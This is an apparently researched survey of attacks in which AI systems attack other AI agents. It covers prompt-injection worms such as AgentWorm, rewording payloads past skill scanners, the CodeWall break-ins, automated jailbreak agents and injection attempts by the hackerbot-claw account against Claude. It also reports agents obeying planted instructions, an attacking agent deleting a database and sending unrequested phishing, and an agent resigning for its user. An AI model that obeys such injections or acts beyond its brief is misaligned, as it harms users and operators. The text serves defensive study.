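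The researchers delivered the command in three ways. In the first, a user typed it to an agent with access to a command line. In the second, a document contained it in tiny white text, and the agent retrieved the document while answering an innocent question. In the third, the agent that read the document had no command line, so it asked a second agent, which had one, to run the command.

The typed command worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), the poisoned document on 15 (83.3%), and the request from another agent on all 18. These percentages are shares of models, not attack success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so a model that refused 17 times out of 18 would count the same as one that never refused.

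The results for individual wordings are better evidence that the route matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the program for none of the six wordings when they appeared in a document, but for five when another agent made the request. Claude Opus 4 ran it for one wording in a document and for five from another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that safety training has concentrated on how models deal with people, so models apply weaker checks to requests from other AI systems. They add that models tend to treat having a tool as permission to use it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The second agent's standing instructions said that other agents would call on it "to complete specific operations", so it may have run the command because it was following those instructions.

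The second agent also received a cleaner message. In the first two versions, the command came with text that urged the model to act without asking for confirmation, partly in odd spellings, or to ignore everything it knew. The first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent saw neither this suspicious wording nor the document it came from. The researchers don't report a test in which a human user typed the bare command, which they would have needed to separate trust in other agents from the effect of a cleaner message. The distinction may not matter much to a company that operates such a system, because the program runs either way.

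Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models a narrower tool, meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. A user or a poisoned document could still trick the models into attaching the malicious command to the address being checked. The same trick failed when the request came from another agent, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool was a file-search program with a built-in option for running other commands. The 100% figure therefore depends on what the second agent's tools can do, as well as on how readily the model follows requests from other agents.

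### AgentWorm

Researchers had so far mostly attacked assistants and agents that they had built for the purpose. AgentHopper went a step beyond this by spreading among AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts it as one of only three AI worms among the 36 attacks it surveys. In *AgentWorm*, released in March 2026 and later revised, Zhang, Wei and colleagues went further and ran a worm on an unmodified copy of software that tens of thousands of people use.

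The target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each agent has a manual called AGENTS.md, a text file that the software loads into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file, and by default the software doesn't check who asked for the edit.

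The worm works in three phases, which Zhang and colleagues call persistence, execution and propagation. In one recorded run, an infected agent named Alice welcomed a new agent, Bob, to a group chat and asked it to add some setup steps to its manual. Bob took this for a legitimate request and made the edit 25 seconds later, which made the worm a permanent part of Bob's instructions. The new text made Bob run the attacker's command immediately and at the start of each later session, and pass on the same steps whenever it was active in a shared chat. When a third agent, Carol, joined and said hello, Bob welcomed it with the steps, and Carol accepted them. The whole exchange took two minutes and twenty seconds.

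Alice sent the steps as text in the chat. Zhang and colleagues also tested two other routes. In one, the infected agent shared a link to a web page containing the steps. In the other, it recommended a malicious "skill", an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, where anyone can publish after an automated malware scan. They combined each route with three payloads: one collected information about the computer, one wasted its processing power, and one regularly fetched new commands from the attacker's website.

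Each of the nine combinations was tested 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, but the rate varied widely between models and vectors.

| Model | Web page | Marketplace skill | Chat message | All vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
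| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The marketplace was the most effective route overall, probably because an agent expects a skill to come with setup instructions. GLM-5 followed a skill's instructions 90% of the time but was less likely to follow those in web pages and chat messages. The 82% figure may overstate the worm's success, though. Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the figure may leave out the agent's decision to install a stranger's skill.

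Repeated attempts also helped the worm spread. An infected agent could try each target three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt, and it wrote its own follow-up messages if the target hesitated. On the first attempt, the worm succeeded 54% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 22% against Kimi-K2.5. Further attempts raised these rates to 78% and 40%. A person wrote the payload, but the infected agent argued for it, which makes this one of the few points at which the AI system does some of the attacker's work.

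In 90 further trials, no agent removed the text from the manual during five restarts. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the attacker's command after saving it, but some of the agents that refused still passed the worm on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who watched only for malicious commands would not detect them.

### Long chains and paraphrased text

Zhang and colleagues then let the worm spread from agent to agent for up to five hops in each of 90 chains. The chains averaged 4.8 hops when the worm spread through a marketplace skill, 4.1 through a web page and 3.0 through chat messages.

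The difference arises because a link or a skill leads every victim to the same file, while in a chat each infected agent has to write the instructions out again, and models tend to paraphrase. After a few hops, a "Coordinator directive" had become a "Peer suggestion", and the setup steps had grown vague. As a safeguard, each victim was asked to paste back its edited manual for a word-by-word check, but the text still drifted. The drift helps the attacker in one way, since a filter that looks for an exact string will miss the altered copies.

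No chain could go beyond five hops, so the experiment can't show how much further the worm would have spread through a link or a skill. These chains also seem to have run entirely on Minimax-M2.5, the default model for the experiments and the most compliant of the five. In a group of agents running different models, a chain could end at the first agent that refused.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the worm on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program from Nous Research, to find out whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills against more than 65 rules, and it blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers rewrote the payloads to avoid the patterns the scanner looks for, all of them passed. The researchers also had to delay the attack, because Hermes reads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it. The adapted worm succeeded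 in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

Zhang and colleagues think this confirms that the problem lies in a common way of building agents. That seems broadly right, since both programs let an agent save a stranger's instructions and later treat them as its own. But the test again used only Minimax-M2.5, and Hermes is similar to OpenClaw. It can take skills from the same marketplace and has a tool for importing an OpenClaw setup. Hermes's two extra barriers also lowered the attack's success rate considerably.

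### The settings that stopped AgentWorm

The researchers tested defences on four of the five models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. Without any defence, the worm succeeded 65% of the time on these four.

The researchers first added written warnings of the kind that OpenClaw users share with one another. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate to 55%. Telling the agent to treat messages and web pages as data, never as instructions, reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning prohibited the agent from changing its own files in response to instructions in a message, web page or skill, and the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. The warning and the worm's instructions often ended up in the same file with the same authority, and the model tended to follow whichever contained more definite steps.

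OpenClaw can restrict an agent's command line to a short list of harmless commands. With this setting on, no payload ran, but the worm still got into the manual 75% of the time and spread to other agents 70% of the time, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool.

Only OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the infection, and it did so in every trial. It confines all the agent's tools, including the one that edits files, to a temporary environment that is deleted at the end of the session, along with any changes to the manual. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a structural guarantee because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It does depend on the sandbox having no holes. The sandbox will also discard edits that the owner wanted, a drawback that the trials didn't measure.

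To see who used these settings, the researchers collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on the code-sharing site GitHub on 27 April 2026. Of the usable files, 14 came from active deployments and 36 were backups of setups that people had run. None of these 50 had the sandbox on or restricted the command line. Many owners did care about security, since 29 of the 36 backups required a password or similar check from anyone connecting to the agent. That check doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined.

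Fifty files are a small sample of more than 40,000 copies, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. For the 36 backups, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true share with command restrictions could be as high as 9.7%. Still, the finding fits users' complaints. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before loosening the setting. The researchers recommend that OpenClaw have the sandbox on by default, which would protect people who never look at their settings.

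### Worms that cross from one framework to another

AgentWorm needed something to start a new session or prompt a reply, and in the trials the researchers' scripts did this. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a May 2026 preprint, Zha and Wang removed that step by using the agents' own timers. Many agents have a heartbeat, a feature that runs them at regular intervals to check a file for unfinished work. If an attacker gets text into that file, the agent reads it at the next heartbeat.

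Zha and Wang first looked for every place where such text could survive. They wrote a program that reads an agent framework's source code and traces which stored text later returns to the model. In three open-source frameworks, it found 31 "carriers", meaning files or other stored data that the agent can write to and the model will read again. The frameworks had 11, 12 and 8 carriers.

The attack starts with a message from an ordinary account in a shared channel. The agent saves the attacker's text, or its own version of it, in a carrier. At the next heartbeat, the model treats the saved text as a task and posts it to a shared channel, where another agent picks it up and does the same. Zha and Wang report three-hop chains within each framework, and another that crossed between frameworks without any change to the payload. No person acted after the first message. Of all these experiments,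 this one comes closest to an attack with no human action on either side, although people sent the first message and set up the agents.

The worm could also gain privileges as it spread. In one test, an infected agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the text to an agent that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. This resembles what Lupinacci and colleagues saw, but here the two agents communicated through a shared messaging channel.

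Zha and Wang found that models obeyed the attacker more often when the text arrived in the user prompt, which normally holds the current request, than in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. Of the 31 carriers, 26 feed into the user prompt and five into the system prompt. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user prompt as a direct order and the system prompt as background, and that text near the end of the input carries more weight. If they are right, a list of pending tasks is a better target than the file that defines the agent's identity.

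The size of this effect is hard to judge because the results table gives compliance only as "High" for the user prompt and "Lower" for the system prompt. Zha and Wang left the exact rates for a later version. They also withheld the names and versions of the frameworks, the locations of the carriers and the payloads while the developers worked on repairs. This was responsible, but nobody else can yet check the work. They report 100% compliance for two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without giving the number of trials. Both are small models that were already old when the preprint appeared.

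Zha and Wang also tried to overcome the paraphrasing that shortened AgentWorm's chat chains. They had one model write candidate payloads, a second summarise and reword them as a busy agent might, and a third judge whether the result would still persist and spread. The selected payloads kept more of their meaning than ordinary ones, though heavy compression still damaged the exact wording. The preprint again gives no figures for the trend. If the method works as described, agents' rewording of a worm's text is a weak protection against its spread.

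In one of their smaller tests, Zha and Wang stopped an agent in one framework from writing files. The worm could no longer persist, but the agent still passed it on. This bears on AgentWorm's sandbox result because Zhang and colleagues checked for propagation only in a fresh channel after the infection, so they would have missed an agent that forwarded the text immediately but did not retain it. A sandbox that erases the worm at the end of a session may therefore still let it spread during the session. When Zha and Wang blocked both file writes and messages, they stopped the worm but also kept the agent from doing its ordinary work. Their preferred defence, RTW-A, is meant to keep stored outside text away from a model that can take dangerous actions.

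### How far the testbeds resemble real networks

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on one computer and connected them through a simulated chat channel. A real group chat includes people, who might ask why one agent is telling another to edit its manual. It also contains many other messages, so a model is less likely to attend to any single one, and some platforms would shorten or block the worm's text. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop, but their projection for all 40,000 copies of OpenClaw uses the rates from the testbed.

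The use of default settings is easier to defend. An experiment on an unprotected agent is weak evidence about a careful company's agents, but the GitHub survey suggests that many OpenClaw users never changed the defaults. The choice of models is a more serious weakness. None of AgentWorm's five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the other experiments used models from those companies that have since been replaced. How a current frontier model would respond to an infected agent is unknown, and AgentWorm's results varied too widely between models, from 40% to 84%, to support a prediction.

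The studies have also received uneven outside review. The Morris II paper appeared at a major computer security conference in 2025, while AgentWorm and Zha and Wang's study are preprints. AgentWorm has at least one inconsistency that a reviewer might have caught. It says in one place that fewer than five of 393 shared instruction templates protect the agent's own files, and in another that none do. This doesn't affect the trials, but the paper's numbers are worth checking before anyone bases policy on them.

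In nearly all these experiments, people also wrote the first payload, and the infected agents only copied, reworded or argued for it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that instead studies each computer it reaches and writes a new attack for it. The worm carries a language model that runs on hardware the worm controls. Its creators tested it inside a closed virtual network.

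## Tests that set an autonomous AI attacker against an AI target

Machines were breaking into one another's software without human help well before language models could. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven teams each entered a computer system and could not intervene once the contest began. The organisers gave every system the same unfamiliar programs, in which they had planted flaws. Each system had to find them, patch its own copies without breaking them, and exploit its rivals' copies. Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

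The finalists relied heavily on fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for a crash) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs lead to which part of a program). Both methods suit software that crashes when something goes wrong, but they are much less useful on a website where the flaw is a missing permission check, which doesn't cause a crash.

An attacker built on a language model can attack that sort of website because it can read the documentation and error messages that developers write for one another. It can also attack another model by talking to it. In a test published in March 2026 by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, the company's agent tried both kinds of attack on the same target company.

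### CodeWall and the recruitment agents

Jack & Jill is a London recruitment platform with two voice agents. Jack coaches job-seekers and Jill helps companies hire. Candidates log in by email, while companies must use a Google or Microsoft account. CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes how its agent got from the candidates' side to the companies' side by combining four bugs.

A tool for improving CVs would fetch any secure web address a visitor gave it, including the platform's internal ones. The agent used this tool to read the platform's technical documentation and the settings of its login service. The settings showed that developers had left a test mode on, which let anyone log in as a candidate with an unverified email address and a fixed code. The function that grants administrator rights checked that a user had logged in, but not that they had used the company login. Another function added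 users to a company based on their email domain, without checking that they owned the address.

A human tester might have dismissed the fourth bug because Google or Microsoft would normally verify the email address, but test mode removed that safeguard. The agent made up an address on CodeWall's domain, joined CodeWall's existing account on the platform and became an administrator. It could then read colleagues' details and a signed contract, and edit job posts. CodeWall reported the flaws, and Jack & Jill patched them within an hour.

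CodeWall says the agent chained the bugs "within an hour", but its timeline shows the assessment starting on 28 February and the takeover confirmed on 5 March. The hour may cover only part of the agent's running time. CodeWall demonstrated the takeover only on its own account. It says the same attack would have worked on any other company's account, which is plausible because nothing in the chain depended on which company owned the account.

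The agent had much less success against the model. Connection details for Jack's voice service were available without a login, so the agent generated speech clips and played them to Jack over 28 rounds. It first posed as an ordinary candidate, asked about Jack's tools and tried to build rapport, then tried to extract Jack's standing instructions, which Jack refused to reveal. When the agent posed as a journalist and congratulated the company on raising $20 million, Jack claimed to be a fan and confirmed the figure, but the agent had just supplied it. When the agent posed as Donald Trump, said he had bought the company and demanded all its data, Jack called him "Mr. President" and referred him to the humans in charge.

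The agent got a few silly conversations out of the model but no secrets. It could reach Jack without an account because another login check was missing from the ordinary software.

The test is evidence of how much a person can leave to an attacking agent. CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, chose Jack & Jill because he wanted to set AI against AI, but he told CIO.com that the only specific instruction was "hack this target" (*Jack & Jill went up the hill*, 2026). He didn't know the agent could produce speech until he saw it making the files. He also said that, during development, the agent had deleted an entire database on one internal test target and sent a phishing email that nobody had asked for. CodeWall has since added restrictions.

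### The break-in at McKinsey

CodeWall had started a test of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, on the same day. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the company's agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's policy of accepting reports from outside researchers, and people at CodeWall agreed. The agent started with only the firm's domain name.

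The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's functions, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. The developers had protected the search terms against SQL injection, but not the names of the fields that held them. The agent noticed that the database's error messages included those names. It then sent 15 probes, learning a bit more about the hidden query from each error, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says this took two hours and gave the agent read and write access to the whole production database, including 46.5 million chat messages.

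The same database held the instructions for Lilli's models. An attacker with write access could have changed the advice that 43,000 employees received by editing a line of stored text, without deceiving a model. CodeWall didn't try this. A security director quoted by The Stack thought people were overlooking this part of the finding because stolen data is a more familiar kind of loss.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. This doesn't directly contradict CodeWall, which counted the data it could reach and says it accessed only the minimum needed to prove the flaws. But outsiders can't check those counts. In *McKinsey's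 Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo points out that CodeWall never published the exact commands. He considers the attack credible in outline and classes it as a failure of ordinary application security.

The security company Ethiack reports a similar result for OpenClaw, the agent that AgentWorm infected. In *When AI hacks AI, the victims are still human*, its chief executive, Monteiro, writes that the company's AI tester examined OpenClaw's open-source code and took less than two hours to find a flaw that could let an attacker take over a user's account.

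All three successful attacks were against software around a model. They count as AI-on-AI attacks in the strict sense, but a patch can fix each of the flaws they used. The two companies that chose to publish these successes sell AI testers, and neither says how many targets its agent failed to get into.

### Reasoning models as persuaders

Jack's refusals came from one product in one test. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether one model can persuade another to ignore its safety training. The four attackers, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, were all reasoning models, which work through a problem in private notes before answering. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

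The researchers gave each attacker one of 70 harmful goals, with advice on persuasion and handling refusals. The attacker opened with "Hi!" and then had ten turns without human help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges' scores.

"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 goals drew a top-scoring reply at least once across 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten turns each. Only 7.89% of individual replies got the top score even for cybercrime, the category with the most successes.

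Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply for 90% of the 70 goals and GPT-4o for 61%, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two goals. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it kept explaining its tactics to the target. It also sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

When the researchers put the harmful requests to the targets directly, no target averaged more than 0.6 out of 5, so the conversation clearly mattered. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, it produced four top-scoring replies out of 900. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to these attacks and warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation gets better at undoing other models' safety training.

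The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the attacks. Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model but mostly failed, and a single non-reasoning attacker provides little basis for comparison. The attackers were also less independent than "autonomous" suggests. They didn't appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and most of their tactics came from the researchers' instructions.

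This experiment also differs from a zero-click takeover. The attacker spoke to the targets as their user, and the targets had no tools, so the worst result was dangerous text. An attacker emailing the furniture shop has to get the AI there to obey a message from someone other than its user.

### How newer models fare

Newer models resist attacks better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were freely available Qwen models whose safety training had been removed, so they never refused to attack.

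The most effective method was a tree search, in which the attacker writes several versions of a prompt, drops those that work poorly and develops the rest. This method succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each of these two models.

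Against Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the target, worked almost as often as the full adaptive search, succeeding on 7.6% of requests. The same method worked on only 0.4% against Fable 5. The newest of the three models was not the safest, though some of this difference may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1.

Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the reply was harmful. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes the attack software had flagged. Success rates based on a single automated judge may therefore be far too high.

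An attacker model can also make a target look safer than it is by refusing to attack it. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with five conversations per target, the attacker refused to attack Gemini 3.1 Pro on three turns. Attacks succeeded in two conversations with Opus 4.6 and in one each with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the GPT-5.2 case involved a real change of strategy after a refusal.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) came closer to the furniture shop's situation. In its 21 scenarios the target has a job, such as answering support tickets or deciding on a scientific paper, and the attacker usually controls only one of the texts the target reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. After every round the attacker saw the target's reply and how the scoring program had judged it. The target began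 each round with no memory of the previous one.

In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and they succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests ended. A test limited to one round would have made the agents look nearly immune.

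The design accounts for part of the jump, because Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios to let attacks succeed over several rounds. Against Franco's targets, most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Jain and colleagues' targets had jobs but no working tools. An attacker won by getting a password into a reply, for instance, or a bad paper accepted, and nobody tested whether the same message would have made an agent send the password anywhere.

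### What repeated tries add

After a failed attempt, an adaptive attacker can read the target's reply, work out what might have gone wrong and change its attack, while an attacker with a fixed payload can only resend it. Resending the same payload still improves the attacker's odds if success depends partly on chance. Reading replies also carries a risk, because a defender can plant an injection in them that targets the attacking agent.

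Suppose each email to the furniture shop has a 2% chance of hijacking its agent, and that the tries are independent, so one failure says nothing about the next. A single email fails with probability 0.98, and 100 in a row all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Under these assumptions, an attacker who sends a hundred emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one past a model that resists 98% of attacks.

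Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 87%. It would be lower if the 2% were an average over very different targets. For example, if one shop in 50 had an agent that always obeyed the email and the other 49 had agents that never did, an attacker who picked a shop at random would have a 2% chance of success, whether it sent that shop one email or a hundred.

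In a follow-up test by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted a paper because of a forged instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the password in 3 of 60 and accepted the paper in 26. An average over both tasks would be a poor guide to how often either model fails at either task.

Repeated tries can also fail for the same reason, since a model that reliably refuses a certain kind of request will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too. Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory to test how much it contributed. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that record had the same 15 tries and won none. The test is small, but the record would have made no difference if tries had been independent with a fixed chance of success.

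An attacker that learns becomes more likely to succeed with each try, so a calculation based on the first try underestimates the risk. Against Opus 4.6, the first-round success rate was zero. A calculation from that rate would give a zero chance of success over any number of tries, but the attackers eventually reached 7.9%.

Memory also helps the target. In a further control experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the target started afresh each round, and 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. The furniture shop's agent is in the weaker position if it handles every email as a new case, because only the attacker remembers yesterday's failed attempt. Showing the agent a sender's earlier messages might help until the attacker switches to a new address.

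Jain and colleagues also replayed successful message sequences unchanged. These worked in 67% of replays against the same model but only 12% against a different model. This makes it more likely that a worm that always sends the same text would stall in a network of different models.

### A helper that attacks its client

The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests had to act as users, but in a real network, an agent may ask for help from another agent that turns out to be hostile. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this kind of attack in 2025 and called it agent session smuggling.

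Unit 42's attack relies on Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another and keep a conversation going while they work. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that sent questions about the news to a malicious remote research assistant. Before returning its answer, the research assistant asked the financial assistant extra questions, as if it needed the details to finish the job. The financial assistant replied with its chat history with the user, its standing instructions and a list of its tools. In a second demonstration, the research assistant told the financial assistant to buy shares, and the financial assistant did so without asking the user.

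The user had made an ordinary request and would normally see only the final answer, so the attack is zero-click in the broad sense. Unlike the ServiceNow attack, which relied on fixed text in a ticket, this one had extra turns in which the attacker could learn what tools its client had and then ask for one by name. However, the attacker must first become the helper that a client chooses to consult, and Unit 42 set up both agents itself.

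### Attackers that developers train

The attackers so far were general-purpose models given instructions, but a developer can also train a model specifically to attack. In December 2025 OpenAI described one that it uses against the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI trains this model by reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries many injections and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

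The attacker can also test an injection in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then uses the record to revise the injection, and can repeat this several times before settling on a final version.

In one attack the AI attacker found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to users. Researchers outside the companies have used adaptive attackers in much the same way to break published defences.

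OpenAI's attacker can read the browser agent's private reasoning, which criminals normally can't do. That should help OpenAI find some attacks first, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI finds the same ones a criminal would. Jain and colleagues found that three attacker models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone, although with three times as many contests. A browser agent that has learned to resist one attacker may still have weaknesses that another would find.

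Other people can train attackers too, and they may not need a large model. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes "investigator agents" that also learn by reinforcement. Some have jailbroken much larger models despite having only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which makes them small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

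## Incidents outside the laboratory

Real attacks are harder to study than laboratory experiments because the records have gaps, victims see only the attempts that leave traces, and an attacker can lie about who or what it is. Still, several incidents in 2026 left enough evidence to examine whether an AI system directed the attack and whether an AI system was compromised by it.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

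Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where a stranger can propose a change by opening a pull request. This often starts a continuous integration (CI) workflow automatically. Some projects let the workflow run with the project's own permissions so that it can add labels or correct formatting. That is dangerous if the workflow also runs code from the pull request, because the stranger's code gets the same permissions.

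In February 2026 a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began searching for this mistake and a few related ones. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) tracks the account's attacks on seven projects up to 2 March. Sharma writes for StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI workflows.

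Apart from its attempts on AI agents, the account always tried to make a project's machine download and run a script from the attacker's website, but it varied where it hid the command. In awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the account added the command to a script that automatically checked the quality of each submission. Within 18 hours, four attempts failed for technical reasons and then two worked. The last one also sent the attacker a token (a password for programs) that allowed changes to the project's code.

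In a project called Akri, the account put the command at the top of a script and then posted a comment that triggered a workflow to run it. Any GitHub user could have done this, because the workflow did not check who had posted the comment. On a Microsoft project, the account hid the command in the name of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code), which a workflow copied into a command line. At Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, it hid the command in a file name. It tried a branch name again on RustPython, but the command was garbled on arrival and the download did not happen.

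The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. One of its workflows ran the attacker's code at 03:28 UTC on 28 February and leaked a powerful token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to add a message to the project's README, saying that the token was now revoked and "You're safe now, king". According to Sharma's summary of a disclosure by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, someone with the token then made the project private, put an empty one in its place, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious file for Trivy's code-editor extension. This fits badly with the attacker's claim to be helping, but anyone with the token could have done it, and Sharma doesn't show that a single attacker was responsible for everything.

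Sharma's article gives three different counts of successful attacks: "at least 4", five and "at least 6". The differences make sense if each count uses a different standard of proof. The attacker's code clearly ran at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, and Datadog has confirmed that it ran at Datadog too. Microsoft is a probable fifth, because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. RustPython is a sixth only if a garbled command counts as a success.

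Sources also disagree on the number of targets. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's own report, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count nine repositories (the stores in which projects keep their code) and 16 pull requests, using the activity log that GitHub still held after the attacker's account had disappeared. Sharma lists seven repositories and at least 12 pull requests. One of the repositories missing from Sharma's list is Datadog's main one, where the attacker's account tried to hijack an AI agent.

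### Eleven hours at Datadog

Datadog's account includes a timeline precise to the second for most events. It begins at 5:26:25 UTC on 27 February.

| Time since the first pull request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | hackerbot-claw opens a pull request with a command hidden in a file name |
| 17 seconds | Datadog's workflow runs the command, which fails |
| 33 seconds | Datadog's AI code reviewer raises an alert |
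| 18 minutes | hackerbot-claw opens another pull request, and the workflow runs its command 15 seconds later |
| 20 minutes | The attacker adds a harmless change to the repository, on a new branch |
| 2 hours | hackerbot-claw starts trying to hijack an AI agent in Datadog's main repository |
| 11 hours | Datadog merges a fix |

The alert came 16 seconds after the command ran, so Datadog was lucky that the command failed. A later command succeeded almost 18 minutes after the alert, because the vulnerable workflow was still enabled when the next pull request arrived.

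Restrictions that Datadog had already set up did more to limit the damage. The workflow had permission to change files, but company-wide rules prevented it from changing the main branch or release tags and from approving pull requests. It also had no access to critical secrets, so the attacker could do very little after getting into the repository. At Trivy, a comparable flaw led to the loss of the whole repository because the workflow had access to a much more powerful token.

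Sharma says Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours, but Datadog, which is better placed to know, lists the merge in its timeline at 4:28 p.m., 11 hours after the first pull request.

### Four attempts to hijack Claude

In Datadog's main repository, an agent built on Claude reads each new issue (a bug report or request that anyone can post) and assigns it to a team. In two issues, hackerbot-claw ordered the agent to ignore its instructions. In one, it told the agent to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue and write a "short fun story" about hackerbot-claw. In the other, it told the agent to add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The text named specific rules to ignore, so the attacker had apparently seen some of the agent's standing instructions.

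Claude recognised both attempts as manipulation and refused to comply. Adding the attacker's chosen name to the list would have had no effect anyway, because it didn't belong to a valid user.

The next day, the account targeted ambient-code, a project where Claude reviewed pull requests. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md and treats it as the project's own instructions. ambient-code's workflow loaded this file from the pull request under review, so the attacker could replace it. In the new version, the attacker told Claude to add a line to the README, save the change to the project and post a comment approving the pull request. In another pull request, the attacker presented similar instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes.

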